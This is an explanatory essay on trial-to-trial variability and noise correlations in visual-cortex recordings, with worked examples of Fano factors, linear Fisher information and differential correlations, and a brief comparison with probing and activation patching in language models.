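# Signal and trial-to-trial variability in neural populations, and what carries over to interpreting AI models

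## Signal, noise and repeated trials: the basic measurements

Trial-to-trial variability is how much a neuron's response varies when the same stimulus is repeated. Suppose a neuroscientist shows an animal a striped pattern, counts the electrical pulses (spikes) that a neuron in its visual cortex fires over the next second, then shows the same pattern again. The two counts usually differ. Each presentation is a trial, and neuroscientists usually run many trials and average the counts. The average is the signal, and the difference between a single trial's count and the average is called noise.

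Neuroscientists disagree about what the remainder is. Some think it is noise, meaning randomness in synapses and spiking that limits how precisely neurons can represent anything. Others attribute it to unrecorded causes, such as small movements, changes in arousal or the activity of neurons the electrodes don't reach. A third view is that it is part of the computation, for instance a way for the brain to represent its uncertainty about what it sees. All three could be partly right about the same neuron, so much of the disagreement is about how much each contributes.

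People who study large language models (the networks behind AI chatbots) now do similar work to these neuroscientists. They try to read variables out of a network's internal numbers, and they alter those numbers to see what happens. They also have an advantage over the neuroscientists, because they can repeat a computation almost exactly and record every unit in the network. Despite the resemblance, it is not obvious how much of the neuroscientists' method applies to language models, or how many of their warnings do.

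### From spike counts to clouds of points

A tuning curve plots a neuron's average spike count against some property of the stimulus. A neuron in primary visual cortex (V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex) might fire most for a vertical edge and less as the edge tilts away from vertical. Averbeck, Latham and Pouget (2006), in *Neural correlations, population coding and computation*, describe the standard model as tuning curve plus noise. In symbols, the count of neuron i on one trial is

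r_i = f_i(s) + n_i

where f_i(s) is the height of the tuning curve at stimulus s, and n_i is a deviation that averages to zero over trials.

With several neurons, it helps to treat all the counts from one trial as a single point in a space with one axis per neuron. Two neurons give a plane and three hundred give a 300-dimensional space, but the arithmetic is the same. Repeated trials of one stimulus form a cloud of points around the mean response, and a different stimulus gives a cloud somewhere else. The positions of the clouds' centres are the signal, and the size and shape of each cloud describe the noise.

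### Two neurons, two stimuli, ten trials

The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Each entry is a spike count. The experimenter recorded both neurons at the same time, which matters for everything that follows.

| Trial | Stimulus A, neuron 1 | Stimulus A, neuron 2 | Stimulus B, neuron 1 | Stimulus B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 24 | 12 |
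| 3 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 9 | 18 | 8 |
| 5 | 14 | 7 | 22 | 14 |
| Mean | 10 | 5 | 20 | 10 |

The first step is to measure how variable each neuron is by itself. For stimulus A, neuron 1 deviates from its mean by −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The squared deviations add up to 40, and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of trials) gives a variance of 10. The other three columns also have a variance of 10.

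Raw variance is a poor basis for comparing neurons because it tends to grow with the mean response, as Tolhurst, Movshon and Thompson (1981) reported for visual cortex. Neuroscientists therefore often divide the variance by the mean to get the Fano factor. For neuron 1, this is 10/10 = 1 under stimulus A and 10/20 = 0.5 under stimulus B. For neuron 2, it is 2 under A and 1 under B. The benchmark is a Poisson process, in which spikes occur independently at some rate and the Fano factor is 1 whatever that rate is. Real neurons deviate from this benchmark. *Size tuning of neural response variability in laminar circuits* reports that in macaque V1, firing rates rose and Fano factors fell as the stimulus grew to fill the region of the visual field that drives the neuron.

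Next, do the two neurons deviate together? Under stimulus A, neuron 2's deviations are −2, −4, 0, 4 and 2. Multiply them trial by trial with neuron 1's and the products are 8, 8, 0, 8 and 8, which add up to 32. The noise correlation divides this sum by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares:

32 / √(40 × 40) = 0.8

Under stimulus B the deviations are −4, 4, 0, −2, 2 for neuron 1 and 0, 2, −4, −2, 4 for neuron 2. Their products add up to 20, so the noise correlation is 20/40 = 0.5.

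To get one figure for the pair, an experimenter has to pool the two stimuli, and laboratories do this in slightly different ways. *Visual information is broadcast among cortical areas in discrete channels* used 72 moving striped patterns, subtracted each neuron's mean response to each pattern, and correlated all the leftovers at once. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* also rescaled the counts within each stimulus to a common spread first, which stops the most variable conditions from dominating. In the example all the variances are equal, and both recipes give 0.65. That is far higher than experimenters usually find. Noise correlations in cortex mostly average between 0.01 and 0.2, according to Kohn, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2016) in *Correlations and Neuronal Population Information*. (Five trials would also be hopeless for measuring a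 correlation that small. Chance alone would swamp it.)

The signal correlation is calculated from each neuron's mean response to each stimulus, not from single trials. When the stimulus changes from A to B, neuron 1's mean goes from 10 to 20 and neuron 2's goes from 5 to 10. Both rise, so the signal correlation is +1. With only two stimuli, the correlation is always +1 or −1 unless one of the neurons does not change at all, because two points always lie on a straight line. The measure becomes informative with more stimuli. The study with 72 patterns correlated the 72 means of one neuron with the 72 means of another.

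Signal correlation and noise correlation are logically separate. Neurons with the same tuning can have independent noise, and neurons with opposite tuning can fluctuate together. An experimenter can estimate signal correlation from neurons recorded on different days, but noise correlation requires both counts from the same trial. Shuffling the order of neuron 2's five trials within each stimulus leaves that neuron's mean and variance unchanged, but its deviations are no longer matched to neuron 1's trial by trial. Averaged over all possible orders, the noise correlation is zero.

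The noise covariance matrix contains the variances and the covariance. The covariance is the sum of products divided by 4, so for stimulus A it is 32/4 = 8.

| Stimulus A | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Neuron 2 | 8 | 10 |

The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds each neuron's variance, and the other cells hold the pair's covariance. For many purposes this matrix is more useful than the correlation because, as Kohn and colleagues point out, a correlation mixes variance and covariance, which can affect information differently. Suppose each neuron gained independent variability with a variance of 10. The covariance would still be 8, but the correlation would fall from 0.8 to 8/20 = 0.4, which could be misread as a drop in shared variability. Linear Fisher information, the standard measure of how well a weighted sum of responses can separate two nearby stimuli,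 uses the covariance matrix to describe the noise.

The covariance matrix grows quickly with the number of neurons. Akella, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding*, analysed about 304 simultaneously recorded neurons per mouse. A covariance matrix for 304 neurons has 46,360 distinct entries, and the experimenter has to estimate all of them from the same limited set of repeats.

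### What the subtraction leaves open

Suppose someone analysed the ten trials without knowing there had been two stimuli. They would find that neuron 1 has a mean of 15 and a variance of about 37, so its Fano factor is 2.4 instead of 1 or 0.5. The pair's noise correlation would be 0.82 instead of 0.65. The neurons haven't changed, but without stimulus labels the analyst counts the effect of the stimulus as noise.

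Known conditions are easy to control for. *Age-related changes in behavioural and neural variability in a decision-making task*, for example, sorted trials into nine combinations of side and contrast before computing Fano factors, so that differences between the means would not inflate the variance. Unrecorded variables that change between trials are harder to control for.

Eye movements are a classic source of trial-to-trial variability. Monkeys trained to stare at a point still make tiny involuntary eye movements, which shift the image across the retina. Gur, Beylin and Snodderly (1997), in *Response Variability of Neurons in Primary Visual Cortex (V1) of Alert Monkeys*, tracked the eyes continuously while recording 36 responses of one V1 neuron to a bar sweeping across the region that drove it. In the ten responses during which the eye was nearly still, the neuron fired 38.9 spikes on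 average, with a variance of 21.2. In the first ten responses recorded, regardless of eye movement, the mean was similar, at 40.4, but the variance was 189.4, which raised the Fano factor from about 0.5 to about 4.7. The monkey was fixating well by ordinary standards, with its gaze inside a window of half a degree either side of the target.

That neuron was an illustration, and the typical effect is smaller. Gur and colleagues also fitted curves relating variance to mean response, one for 80 V1 cells with steady eyes and one for 19 randomly chosen cells without selecting for steady eyes. For a cell averaging 40 spikes, the curves give variances of roughly 18 and 65. The second curve is fairly close to that of a Poisson process, and they suggested that the resemblance might come from the haphazard way eye movements interact with stimulus position. If so, a Fano factor near 1 is weak evidence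 that the neuron itself is random.

Recent work extends this from single cells to populations. In *Active sensing explains cortical variability and improves visual information*, Ressmeyer, Rowley and colleagues (2026) recorded V1 in marmosets and found that small eye movements accounted for most of the variability in firing rate that the trial average had missed, and for nearly all of the variability that neurons shared. The cause may differ between species. In *Orofacial behaviors, not eye movements, govern neural activity in mouse visual cortex*, Syeda, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2026) found that movements of the face and mouth, rather than the eyes, predict most of the behaviour-related activity in that area.

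Some of the variation between trials may still be random. According to *Variance in population firing rate as a measure of slow time-scale correlation*, noise might come from basic processes such as the diffusion of vesicles (packets of chemical transmitter) across a synapse, or from other neurons that the electrode did not pick up. Subtracting a mean does not distinguish these sources. In *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021) use the word noise only "in a procedural way", for whatever varies between identical trials. They add that a completely deterministic system could produce such noise if activity related to other stimuli or internal processing interferes with the response.

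The opposite mistake is also possible. If an animal always shifts its gaze when stimulus B appears and never when stimulus A does, the effect of the shift becomes part of the average response to B, and the experimenter counts it as tuning to the stimulus.

### Decoders and perturbations

A decoder is a rule for guessing the stimulus from the neural response. Linear decoders, the most common kind, give each neuron a weight, add up the weighted counts and compare the total with a threshold. In the worked example, a decoder that uses only neuron 2 and classifies any count above 7.5 as "B" gets eight of the ten trials right. One that adds the two neurons' counts and classifies any total above 23 as "B" gets all ten. A real test would choose the weights and threshold on some trials and score them on others, since a flexible enough rule can fit any ten points. Linear decoders appeal to neuroscientists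 partly because a downstream neuron could do something similar, with the strengths of its synapses as the weights. But a successful decoder shows only that the experimenter can recover the stimulus from these neurons, not whether the animal's brain does so.

To test whether the animal uses the information a decoder reads, researchers use perturbations, in which they stimulate or silence some neurons and watch whether behaviour changes. If silencing neuron 2 leaves the animal just as good at telling A from B, the animal can evidently manage without it, however well the decoder did. If performance drops, the result is harder to interpret, because silencing neurons can disturb a good deal besides the information of interest.

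### The same tools in a language model

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, which can be words or fragments of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that blend in information from the surrounding text. It then outputs a probability for each possible next token. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. An activation is the set of numbers the network computes at a given layer and token position. It is a point in a space with one axis per unit, which makes it the closest thing in the model to a population response.

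Keller and Eisenmann also describe how the blending can affect an ambiguous word. The vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. To check this, a researcher could collect the activation at "bat" from several hundred sentences, label each sentence by the word's meaning, and train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. That classifier is a probe, the equivalent of a decoder for a network. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a second network trained to rebuild each activation from a small number of active features out of a large learned set. One feature might be active for sports equipment and another for flying animals, though training does not guarantee features that a person can name. The part of the activation that the features do not rebuild is the reconstruction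 error.

Activation patching is a perturbation in which a researcher runs the model on a sentence about a baseball game and another about a cave, copies the activation at "bat" from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the predicted next words change from "wings" to "innings", that activation affects which meaning of "bat" the model uses. Other perturbations remove a component's contribution (ablation) or add a chosen vector to the activation (steering). After enough of these experiments, researchers may propose a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections that they think produces the behaviour. In this example, the circuit might be the few components and connections that carry information from "baseball" to "bat".

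This picture lacks repeated trials. Running the model twice on the same sentence gives almost exactly the same activation at "bat", so there is almost no noise as neuroscientists define it. But the activation does vary from one baseball sentence to another, and a researcher who averages over those sentences has to decide what to call each sentence's deviation from the average.

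## The view that variability is noise that limits the code

Neuroscientists who treat trial-to-trial variability as noise can point to randomness in a neuron's physical parts. The neuron's voltage depends on ion channels, protein pores in the membrane that open and close at random as heat jostles them. A spike that reaches a synapse also sometimes releases no transmitter, and when it does release some, the effect on the next neuron varies. Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Noise, neural codes and cortical organization*, gathered measurements from slices of cortex in which one incoming spike raised the receiving neuron's voltage by anything from 0.05 to more than 2 millivolts, and the effect varied widely even at the same connection.

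Cortical neurons fire about as irregularly as a Poisson process. A neuron that simply added up its inputs should fire regularly, because irregularities across its thousands of synapses should cancel. William Softky and Christof Koch made this argument in 1993, and Shadlen and Newsome explained it with a Geiger counter rewired to click only after every 40 radioactive decays. The decays come at random, but the clicks are nearly regular. Softky and Koch concluded that neurons respond to precise coincidences among their inputs, in which case the exact timing of a spike could carry information.

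Shadlen and Newsome had a different explanation. They estimated that 10 to 40 excitatory inputs are enough to make a cortical neuron fire, while hundreds probably arrive in a very short time. Unless inhibition cancelled most of that excitation, the neuron would fire at its maximum rate. When excitation and inhibition roughly balance, the voltage wanders, and the neuron fires whenever it happens to cross the threshold. The coincidence theory works only if the effect of each input fades within about a millisecond, but in real membranes it lasts about 8 to 20 milliseconds.

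Shadlen and Newsome (1995), in *Is there a signal in the noise?*, used a simulated neuron with 300 excitatory and 150 inhibitory inputs to test whether a particular pattern of inputs reliably produces a spike. They took the inputs that had arrived just before a spike and replayed them against a fresh background. The neuron did not fire in 70 to 80% of replays. When they let the strength of each input vary, as it does in real synapses, the replayed inputs were no more likely than chance to produce a spike. They compared the pattern of spikes to tea leaves at the bottom of a cup, which reveal only how strong the tea was.

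The simulated neuron was deterministic, though, and would fire at the same moments every time if given the same starting voltage and inputs. So the noise view requires only that downstream neurons cannot decode the irregularity, not that the neuron itself is random. It also requires a balance between excitation and inhibition, and Shadlen and Newsome conceded in 1994 that nobody had good measurements of that balance. They added in *The Variable Discharge of Cortical Neurons* (1998) that variability looks similar across large regions of cortex, which suggests that successive stages of processing neither reduce it nor add to it.

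### Why a bigger pool stops helping

If the timing of spikes is random, the firing rate has to carry the information, and a single neuron gives a poor estimate of that rate over a short time. A neuron firing 100 spikes a second produces about one in any hundredth of a second, but sometimes none and sometimes two or three. A hundred such neurons produce about 100 spikes in the same time, with a standard deviation of 10 if they fire as independent Poisson processes. Averaging over many neurons therefore seems an obvious way to reduce the noise.

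Recordings from the middle temporal area of monkey visual cortex (MT), where most neurons respond to the direction of motion, cast doubt on whether averaging across neurons can remove the noise. In a standard task, a monkey watches a field of flickering dots, some of which drift together, and reports the direction of the drift. Single MT neurons are often about as sensitive to weak motion as the monkey is, even though the monkey has a great many of them and would be expected to do far better than any one. In *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994) recorded pairs of MT neurons simultaneously while repeating the same stimuli. The noise correlation between their spike counts averaged 0.12.

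That is a weak correlation, but a little algebra shows how much it matters. Take N neurons with identical tuning, each with variance σ², and let c be the noise correlation of every pair. The variance of their summed counts is the sum of every entry in the covariance matrix, which has N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of cσ². Averaging divides the sum by N and therefore divides its variance by N²:

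variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)cσ²] / N² = σ²(1 − c)/N + cσ²

The term σ²(1 − c)/N shrinks towards zero as the pool grows. The term cσ² does not contain N, so no number of neurons reduces it. With c = 0.12 and σ² = 1, the formula gives:

| Neurons averaged | Variance if independent | Variance if c = 0.12 | Independent neurons that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.208 | 4.8 |
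| 100 | 0.01 | 0.129 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.121 | 8.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.120 | 8.3 |

A hundred neurons provide 93% of the benefit of an infinite pool, and going from 100 to 1,000 lowers the variance by only 6%. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke point out that the benefit starts to flatten when N is around 1/c, which here is about eight neurons. Sensitivity grows with the square root of the factor by which pooling reduces variance, so even an unlimited pool would be only 2.9 times as sensitive as one of its members. A pool that included less sensitive neurons would do worse, which brings the monkey's sensitivity closer to that of a single neuron.

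Shadlen and Newsome concluded that beyond 100 neurons "adding more neurons is futile", and suggested that the cortex uses pools of roughly that size to send signals. They attributed the limit to redundancy, because neurons that carry the same signal must share some of their inputs, and therefore some of their noise.

### When correlated noise does no harm

The calculation assumes that every neuron has the same tuning and that the decoder weights them all equally. Neither assumption holds for most populations, and an example with two neurons is enough to show how the result changes without them.

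Each trial can be plotted as a point, with neuron 1's spike count on the horizontal axis and neuron 2's on the vertical. If the noise is independent and equally large in both neurons, the trials for each stimulus form a round cloud. A positive noise correlation stretches each cloud into an ellipse that slopes up to the right, because the two counts tend to be high together or low together. If both neurons fire more for stimulus B than for stimulus A, B's cloud lies above and to the right of A's, and the two ellipses stretch towards each other and overlap. If neuron 1 fires more for B but neuron 2 fires less, B's cloud lies below and to the right of A's. The long sides of the ellipses then face each other, and the ellipses overlap less than round clouds would. In this case, a decoder can subtract neuron 2's count from neuron 1's, which cancels much of the shared noise and keeps the difference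 between the stimuli.

In a simple example, two neurons each have a variance of 1 and a mean count that changes by 1 between the stimuli. The best weighted sum of their counts has a score equal to the square of its mean change divided by its variance. Independent neurons score 2. With a noise correlation of 0.5, the score falls to 1.33 if the two means change in the same direction and rises to 4 if they change in opposite directions. Averbeck, Latham and Pouget used similar two-neuron pictures in their 2006 review to show that correlation can raise information, lower it or leave it unchanged.

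*Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki, 2026) shows that a neuron can help the decoder even if it doesn't respond to the stimulus at all. In the example, neuron 1 scores 1 by itself. Adding a second neuron that has a noise correlation of 0.5 with neuron 1 but doesn't respond to the change from A to B raises the score to 1.33, because the decoder can use the second neuron to estimate the noise in the first and subtract it. If the second neuron's mean did change, in the same direction as neuron 1's but half as much, adding it would leave the score at 1.

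Larger populations behave similarly. L. F. Abbott and Peter Dayan were among the first to work this out, in 1999, using a model population whose tuning curves had the same shape but peaked at different stimuli. Kohn and colleagues explain the results by ordering the neurons by preferred stimulus, so that each stimulus produces a hill of activity. If every pair has the same noise correlation, the whole hill rises and falls from trial to trial but stays in the same place. A decoder that reads the hill's position therefore loses little, and information keeps growing as neurons are added. *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells* reports a small improvement in decoding as uniform correlations increase.

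In cortex, however, correlations tend to be stronger between neurons with similar preferences. Neighbouring parts of the hill of population activity then rise and fall together, which distorts its shape and can make it look as though it has shifted sideways. In Abbott and Dayan's kind of population, where tuning curves all have the same height and width, this limits the total information, however many neurons are added. For some years that seemed to explain how noise limits the brain. But real tuning curves differ in height and width, and in later models with that diversity, information could keep growing with the number of neurons under the same pattern of correlations, so any limit had to have a more specific cause.

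### Linear Fisher information

Finding it requires the score from the two-neuron example in a form that works for any number of neurons. Let f′ be the list of tuning-curve slopes, meaning how much each neuron's mean count changes per unit change in the stimulus, and let Q be the noise covariance matrix. A linear decoder with weights w changes its output by wᵀf′ when the stimulus changes by one unit, and noise gives that output a variance of wᵀQw. (The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that wᵀf′ is a weighted sum.) The decoder's score is (wᵀf′)² / wᵀQw. Weights proportional to Q⁻¹f′, where Q⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, make the score as large as possible. That maximum is the linear Fisher information:

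I = f′ᵀQ⁻¹f′

The reciprocal of the linear Fisher information, I, is the variance of the best unbiased linear estimate of the stimulus. If the stimulus is an orientation in degrees and I is 100, that estimate has a variance of 0.01 and a typical error of 0.1 degrees. A nonlinear decoder might do better, but Kohn and colleagues cite evidence that V1's responses to orientation belong to a family of distributions for which the linear measure captures all the Fisher information.

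Moosavi and colleagues write the same quantity, I, in a form that is easier to picture. A cloud of trials has axes, the longest of which runs in the direction of greatest noise. Each axis contributes the square of f′'s component along it, divided by the noise variance in that direction, and I is the sum of these contributions. Noise along an axis perpendicular to f′ therefore doesn't reduce I, however large that noise is.

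### Noise that looks like a change of stimulus

Kohn and colleagues credit Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014) with identifying the correlations that produce a ceiling. They called them differential correlations, because the shared noise lies along f′, the derivative of the tuning curves. When this noise is present, the covariance matrix has two parts:

Q = Q₀ + εf′f′ᵀ

Here Q₀ covers all the other noise, and I₀ = f′ᵀQ₀⁻¹f′ is the information the population would carry if that were the only noise. The entry of f′f′ᵀ for any two neurons is the product of their slopes. The number ε is the strength of the differential correlations.

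To find the new information, look for a vector x that satisfies Qx = f′, because then I = f′ᵀx. Try x = aQ₀⁻¹f′, where a is a number still to be found. Multiplying by Q gives

Qx = af′ + aεf′(f′ᵀQ₀⁻¹f′) = a(1 + εI₀)f′

This equals f′ if a = 1/(1 + εI₀). Therefore

I = f′ᵀx = I₀/(1 + εI₀)

Turning both sides upside down gives 1/I = 1/I₀ + ε. In other words, differential correlations simply add ε to the variance of the best estimate. Nor can a decoder get round them by choosing different weights, since the best weights, Q⁻¹f′, are the old ones multiplied by a. With ε = 0.01:

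| I₀ | I | Share of I₀ that remains | Typical error without differential correlations | Typical error with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 91% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 90.9 | 9% | 0.03 | 0.10 |

If I₀ grows in proportion to the number of neurons, a population 100 times larger has only ten times the information, and no population can carry more information than 1/ε = 100. The effect would be easy to miss in a small population.

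The averaging result for MT is a special case in which all the neurons have the same slope. The product of slopes is then the same for every pair, so a uniform noise correlation is a differential correlation. The information in a pool of identical neurons is therefore limited however large the pool, while a population with varied tuning and the same average correlation may not have this limit.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues proposed that only differential correlations can limit information in this way. Moosavi and colleagues say that the earlier proof covered only certain covariance matrices, and they give a more general one. If the information in larger and larger samples from a fixed population rises towards a ceiling without reaching it, the covariance of any such sample must contain a differential part, with ε equal to one divided by the ceiling. The proof doesn't extend to a population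 that is changing, for instance through the birth of new neurons.

### How noise in the senses reaches every neuron

Noise in the eye would automatically cause noise across thousands of neurons to line up with their tuning slopes, so this alignment need not be a coincidence.

Suppose an animal looks at a vertical grating, and random fluctuations in the retina make the signals leaving the eye resemble those from a grating tilted by 0.1 degrees. Every orientation-tuned neuron in V1 then responds as it would to a real tilt of that size, so its spike count shifts by 0.1 times the slope of its tuning curve. The false tilt varies from trial to trial. If its variance is ε, the covariance it produces between any two neurons is ε times the product of their slopes, which is the differential term. Even if the neurons in V1 worked perfectly, a decoder reading them could not tell a false tilt from a real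 one.

Some such limit is hard to avoid. Kohn and colleagues note that V1 has many more neurons than the retina has output cells, and processing a signal cannot add information that was missing from it. If the retina sends limited information, the information in V1 cannot keep growing in proportion to its number of neurons.

Kanitscheider, Coen Cagli and Pouget (2015), in *Origin of information-limiting noise correlations*, modelled a network of V1 neurons that extracts orientation from a noisy image. The model's noise correlations were consistent with experimental recordings, its information levelled off as the network grew, and the result was consistent with how well subjects discriminate orientations. The model produced these results without randomness inside the cortex or poorly chosen connections. Kanitscheider and colleagues found that when the information in the input is already limited,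 either factor could reduce the network's information further, but they would change the correlations in different ways, which experimenters could test. There are also signs of this pattern in the retina. *Information Geometry of the Retinal Representation Manifold* reports that in a model of the retina, the direction of greatest noise lay close to the direction that best separated stimuli. Shuffling the trials, which removes noise correlations, made the responses easier to tell apart at every population size.

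How much noise limits the code depends partly on where it enters. Random transmitter release at a synapse in V1 mostly affects one neuron, so a large population can average it out. Noise that enters before the signal fans out to many neurons is much harder to remove. Cortical circuits can suppress shared fluctuations. In the balanced networks Kohn and colleagues discuss, inhibition quickly follows excitation and cancels much of the input that neurons share. But these networks cannot remove differential correlations inherited from the input, because that would create information the input never had.

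Differential correlations can come from wasteful processing as well as from the eye. Kohn and colleagues give an extreme example in which many independent neurons encode a variable but only one of them projects to the next area. The next area can then carry no more information about the variable than that one neuron conveyed, however many neurons the area contains. Kohn and colleagues think that imperfect computation is probably a major source of differential correlations, since many of the brain's harder computations are imperfect.

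### Why average correlation is a poor guide

For two decades after the MT study, researchers commonly reported a population's average noise correlation as a measure of how much noise limited its code. A hypothetical population of 10,000 neurons shows how misleading this average can be. Half of the neurons fire one more spike for each degree that a grating tilts to the right, and the other half fire one fewer. Each neuron's spike count has a variance of 10. If their noise is independent, the linear Fisher information is 10,000 × 1/10 = 1,000.

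If we add differential correlations with ε = 0.01, pairs within the same half get a noise correlation of about 0.001, pairs from different halves get about −0.001, and the average is practically zero. The information falls to 91. If instead every pair has a noise correlation of 0.1 and there are no differential correlations, the information rises to 1,111, because the shared noise moves both halves together and the decoder subtracts one half from the other. The population with the much higher average correlation has about twelve times as much information.

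Looking for the harmful part of the correlations pair by pair is also impractical. The chance error in a correlation measured over n trials is about 1/√n, so detecting a correlation of 0.001 in one pair would take something like a million trials. Researchers have instead looked for the ceiling on information in very large recordings, and their results conflict. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* reports that noise correlations limit information, while Moosavi and colleagues find no ceiling in mouse V1.

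Correlations can greatly reduce the information in a population even when that information keeps growing with population size. Kohn and colleagues give an example in which it grows at one-fifth the rate it would in independent neurons, so a population of any size carries only 20% as much. They also describe a model in which correlations increase information in a population of tens of neurons but reduce it in one of thousands, so anyone extrapolating from a small recording could get even the direction of the effect wrong. In 2016 they judged it still unclear whether the changes in correlation that experimenters had measured, for instance between behavioural conditions, made any meaningful difference to information.

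*Not optimal, just noisy*, by Livezey, Sachdeva and colleagues, examines whether real correlations suit the code. It compares the correlations in several sets of recordings with two null models, one built from uniform correlations and the other from factor analysis, which describes shared variability with a few common factors. Earlier studies had often compared real populations with uncorrelated ones and found that the correlations helped. Against the new null models, the real correlations were far from the best available for coding the stimulus. This result would be expected if the correlations were noise, but also if they came from something the experimenters weren't measuring, such as the animal's own movements, since there is no reason for those to be arranged to help a decoder read the stimulus.

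## The view that variability reflects causes nobody recorded

If experimenters are mistaking unrecorded causes for noise, a neuron should respond consistently when they control its input. Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski tested this in 1995 by repeatedly injecting the same electrical current into a neuron in slices of rat cortex. When the current was constant, the spike times drifted apart from one repeat to the next. When it fluctuated rapidly, as the input from thousands of synapses does, the neuron fired at the same times on every repeat, to within about a millisecond.

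The mechanism that turns current into spikes therefore adds little randomness. But injected current bypasses the synapses, so the experiment doesn't test whether random transmitter release adds variability. The result also fits Shadlen and Newsome's account, since their simulated neuron was deterministic. Most of the variability presumably reaches a neuron through its synapses, either because they are unreliable or because the rest of the brain is doing something different on each trial.

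### Activity already under way

A year later, Amos Arieli and colleagues showed how much the rest of the brain can affect a response. They stained the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats with a dye whose brightness follows the cells' voltage, then filmed it before and after a stimulus. To predict the response on a single trial, they added the average response to the activity present just before the stimulus. If the average response at some spot is 10 units, and the activity beforehand is 4 units above its usual level on one trial and 3 below on another, the predictions are 14 and 7. These predictions closely matched the actual responses, which varied greatly from trial to trial, as if the stimulus added roughly the same response each time to the activity already present in the cortex.

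The dye signal sums the voltage of many cells, so it doesn't show how well this would work for the spikes of one neuron. Sooriyaarachchi, Zhan and Baker (2025), in *Cortical state contributions to neuronal response variability in the early visual cortex*, studied single neurons in cats that were paralysed as well as anaesthetised, which largely rules out movement as an explanation. They modelled how each of 154 neurons responded to a rapid series of natural images, then added two signals from nearby electrodes to the model: the spikes of neighbouring neurons, and the local field potential, a slower voltage signal that mostly reflects synaptic input. This raised the median share of variance explained from 12.4% to 19.8%.

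The benefit differed widely, even between neurons recorded at the same time. The extra signals raised the figure from 48.9% to 49.5% for one neuron with fairly consistent responses, and from 5.2% to 17.4% for a much less consistent one. The state of the cortex evidently doesn't affect all neurons equally. If a neuron fluctuates along with its neighbours, something is probably driving them together, but the model can't identify what it is from their activity.

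### What a mouse's movements predict

In awake animals, one possible unrecorded cause is the animal's own movement. In *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) recorded about 11,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice, in nine sessions with six animals. They used calcium imaging, in which neurons containing a fluorescent protein brighten when they fire. The mice could run on a floating ball, in darkness or in front of a blank grey screen.

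The mice had highly structured activity in visual cortex even with nothing to look at. To separate this structure from each neuron's private noise, Stringer and colleagues split the neurons into two groups and looked for patterns in one group that rose and fell with patterns in the other (a method called shared variance component analysis). They called the variance the two groups shared "reliable", because private noise could not produce it. Along the strongest pattern, 97% of the variance was reliable, and about half was along the fiftieth. A single factor such as alertness would not easily produce so many patterns.

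They then tried to predict the 128 strongest patterns from the mouse's behaviour. One model used running speed, pupil size and whisker movement, which are common measures of arousal. A second used a video of the mouse's face, broken down into different kinds of movement. The second model's predictions improved as they added more kinds of movement, up to about 16.

| Predictors | Share of total variance | Share of reliable variance |
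|---|---|---|
| Running, pupil and whisking | 11% | 17% |
| 16 dimensions of facial movement | 21% | 31% |
| Everything the two groups of neurons shared | 67% | 100% |

Adding running, pupil size and whisking to the facial model increased the explained variance by less than 1%. The facial data apparently already contained nearly all the predictive information in those measures, plus a good deal that they lacked.

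The result also held well beyond visual cortex. Using eight probes in each of three mice, Stringer and colleagues recorded about 1,500 to 2,700 neurons at a time across the brain, including frontal cortex, the hippocampus, the thalamus and the midbrain. Facial movement predicted 22% of the total variance on average, or 40% of the estimated maximum. (A summary for general readers puts the predictable share at about 50%, which is higher than the paper's averages.)

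Those mice had no task, but in the same year Simon Musall and colleagues studied mice that did. If a mouse twitches whenever a stimulus appears, either the twitch or the stimulus could account for the neural response. Musall and colleagues therefore measured unique variance, which is how much explained variance a model loses when the researcher removes one set of predictors. According to *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements* (Talluri, Kang and colleagues, 2023), uninstructed movements (those the task didn't require) had far more unique variance in the mice's visual cortex than the task and stimulus together.

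That ranking depends on the experiment. Akella and colleagues found that the stimulus predicted activity in mouse visual cortex better than behaviour did. They suggest three reasons why their result differs from Musall's. Their mice were watching passively, and a natural movie may engage more neurons than brief static images. Akella's team also recorded spikes from single neurons, whereas Musall's team used wide-field imaging, which blurs many cells together.

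### Whether movement is the cause

Three claims about behaviour and variability are easily confused: that behaviour predicts variability, that behaviour causes it, and that variability affects how well neurons represent a stimulus. The mouse recordings are firm evidence of prediction but weaker evidence of causation, despite the word "drive" in the title of the paper by Stringer and colleagues. Movement might change what the animal sees, or a change in arousal might alter both the movement and the neurons.

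In monkeys, most of the link between movement and activity in visual cortex is explained by the effect of movement on the retinal image. Talluri and colleagues filmed the faces and bodies of two macaques while recording 900 units (single neurons, or small groups that the electrodes could not separate) in V1 and nearby visual areas. They fitted the kind of model Musall's team had used in mice. When the monkeys were free to look around, movement made a detectable unique contribution to activity in 67% of units. When the monkeys held their gaze on a point, so that the experimenters knew what image reached the retina, the figure dropped to 5%.

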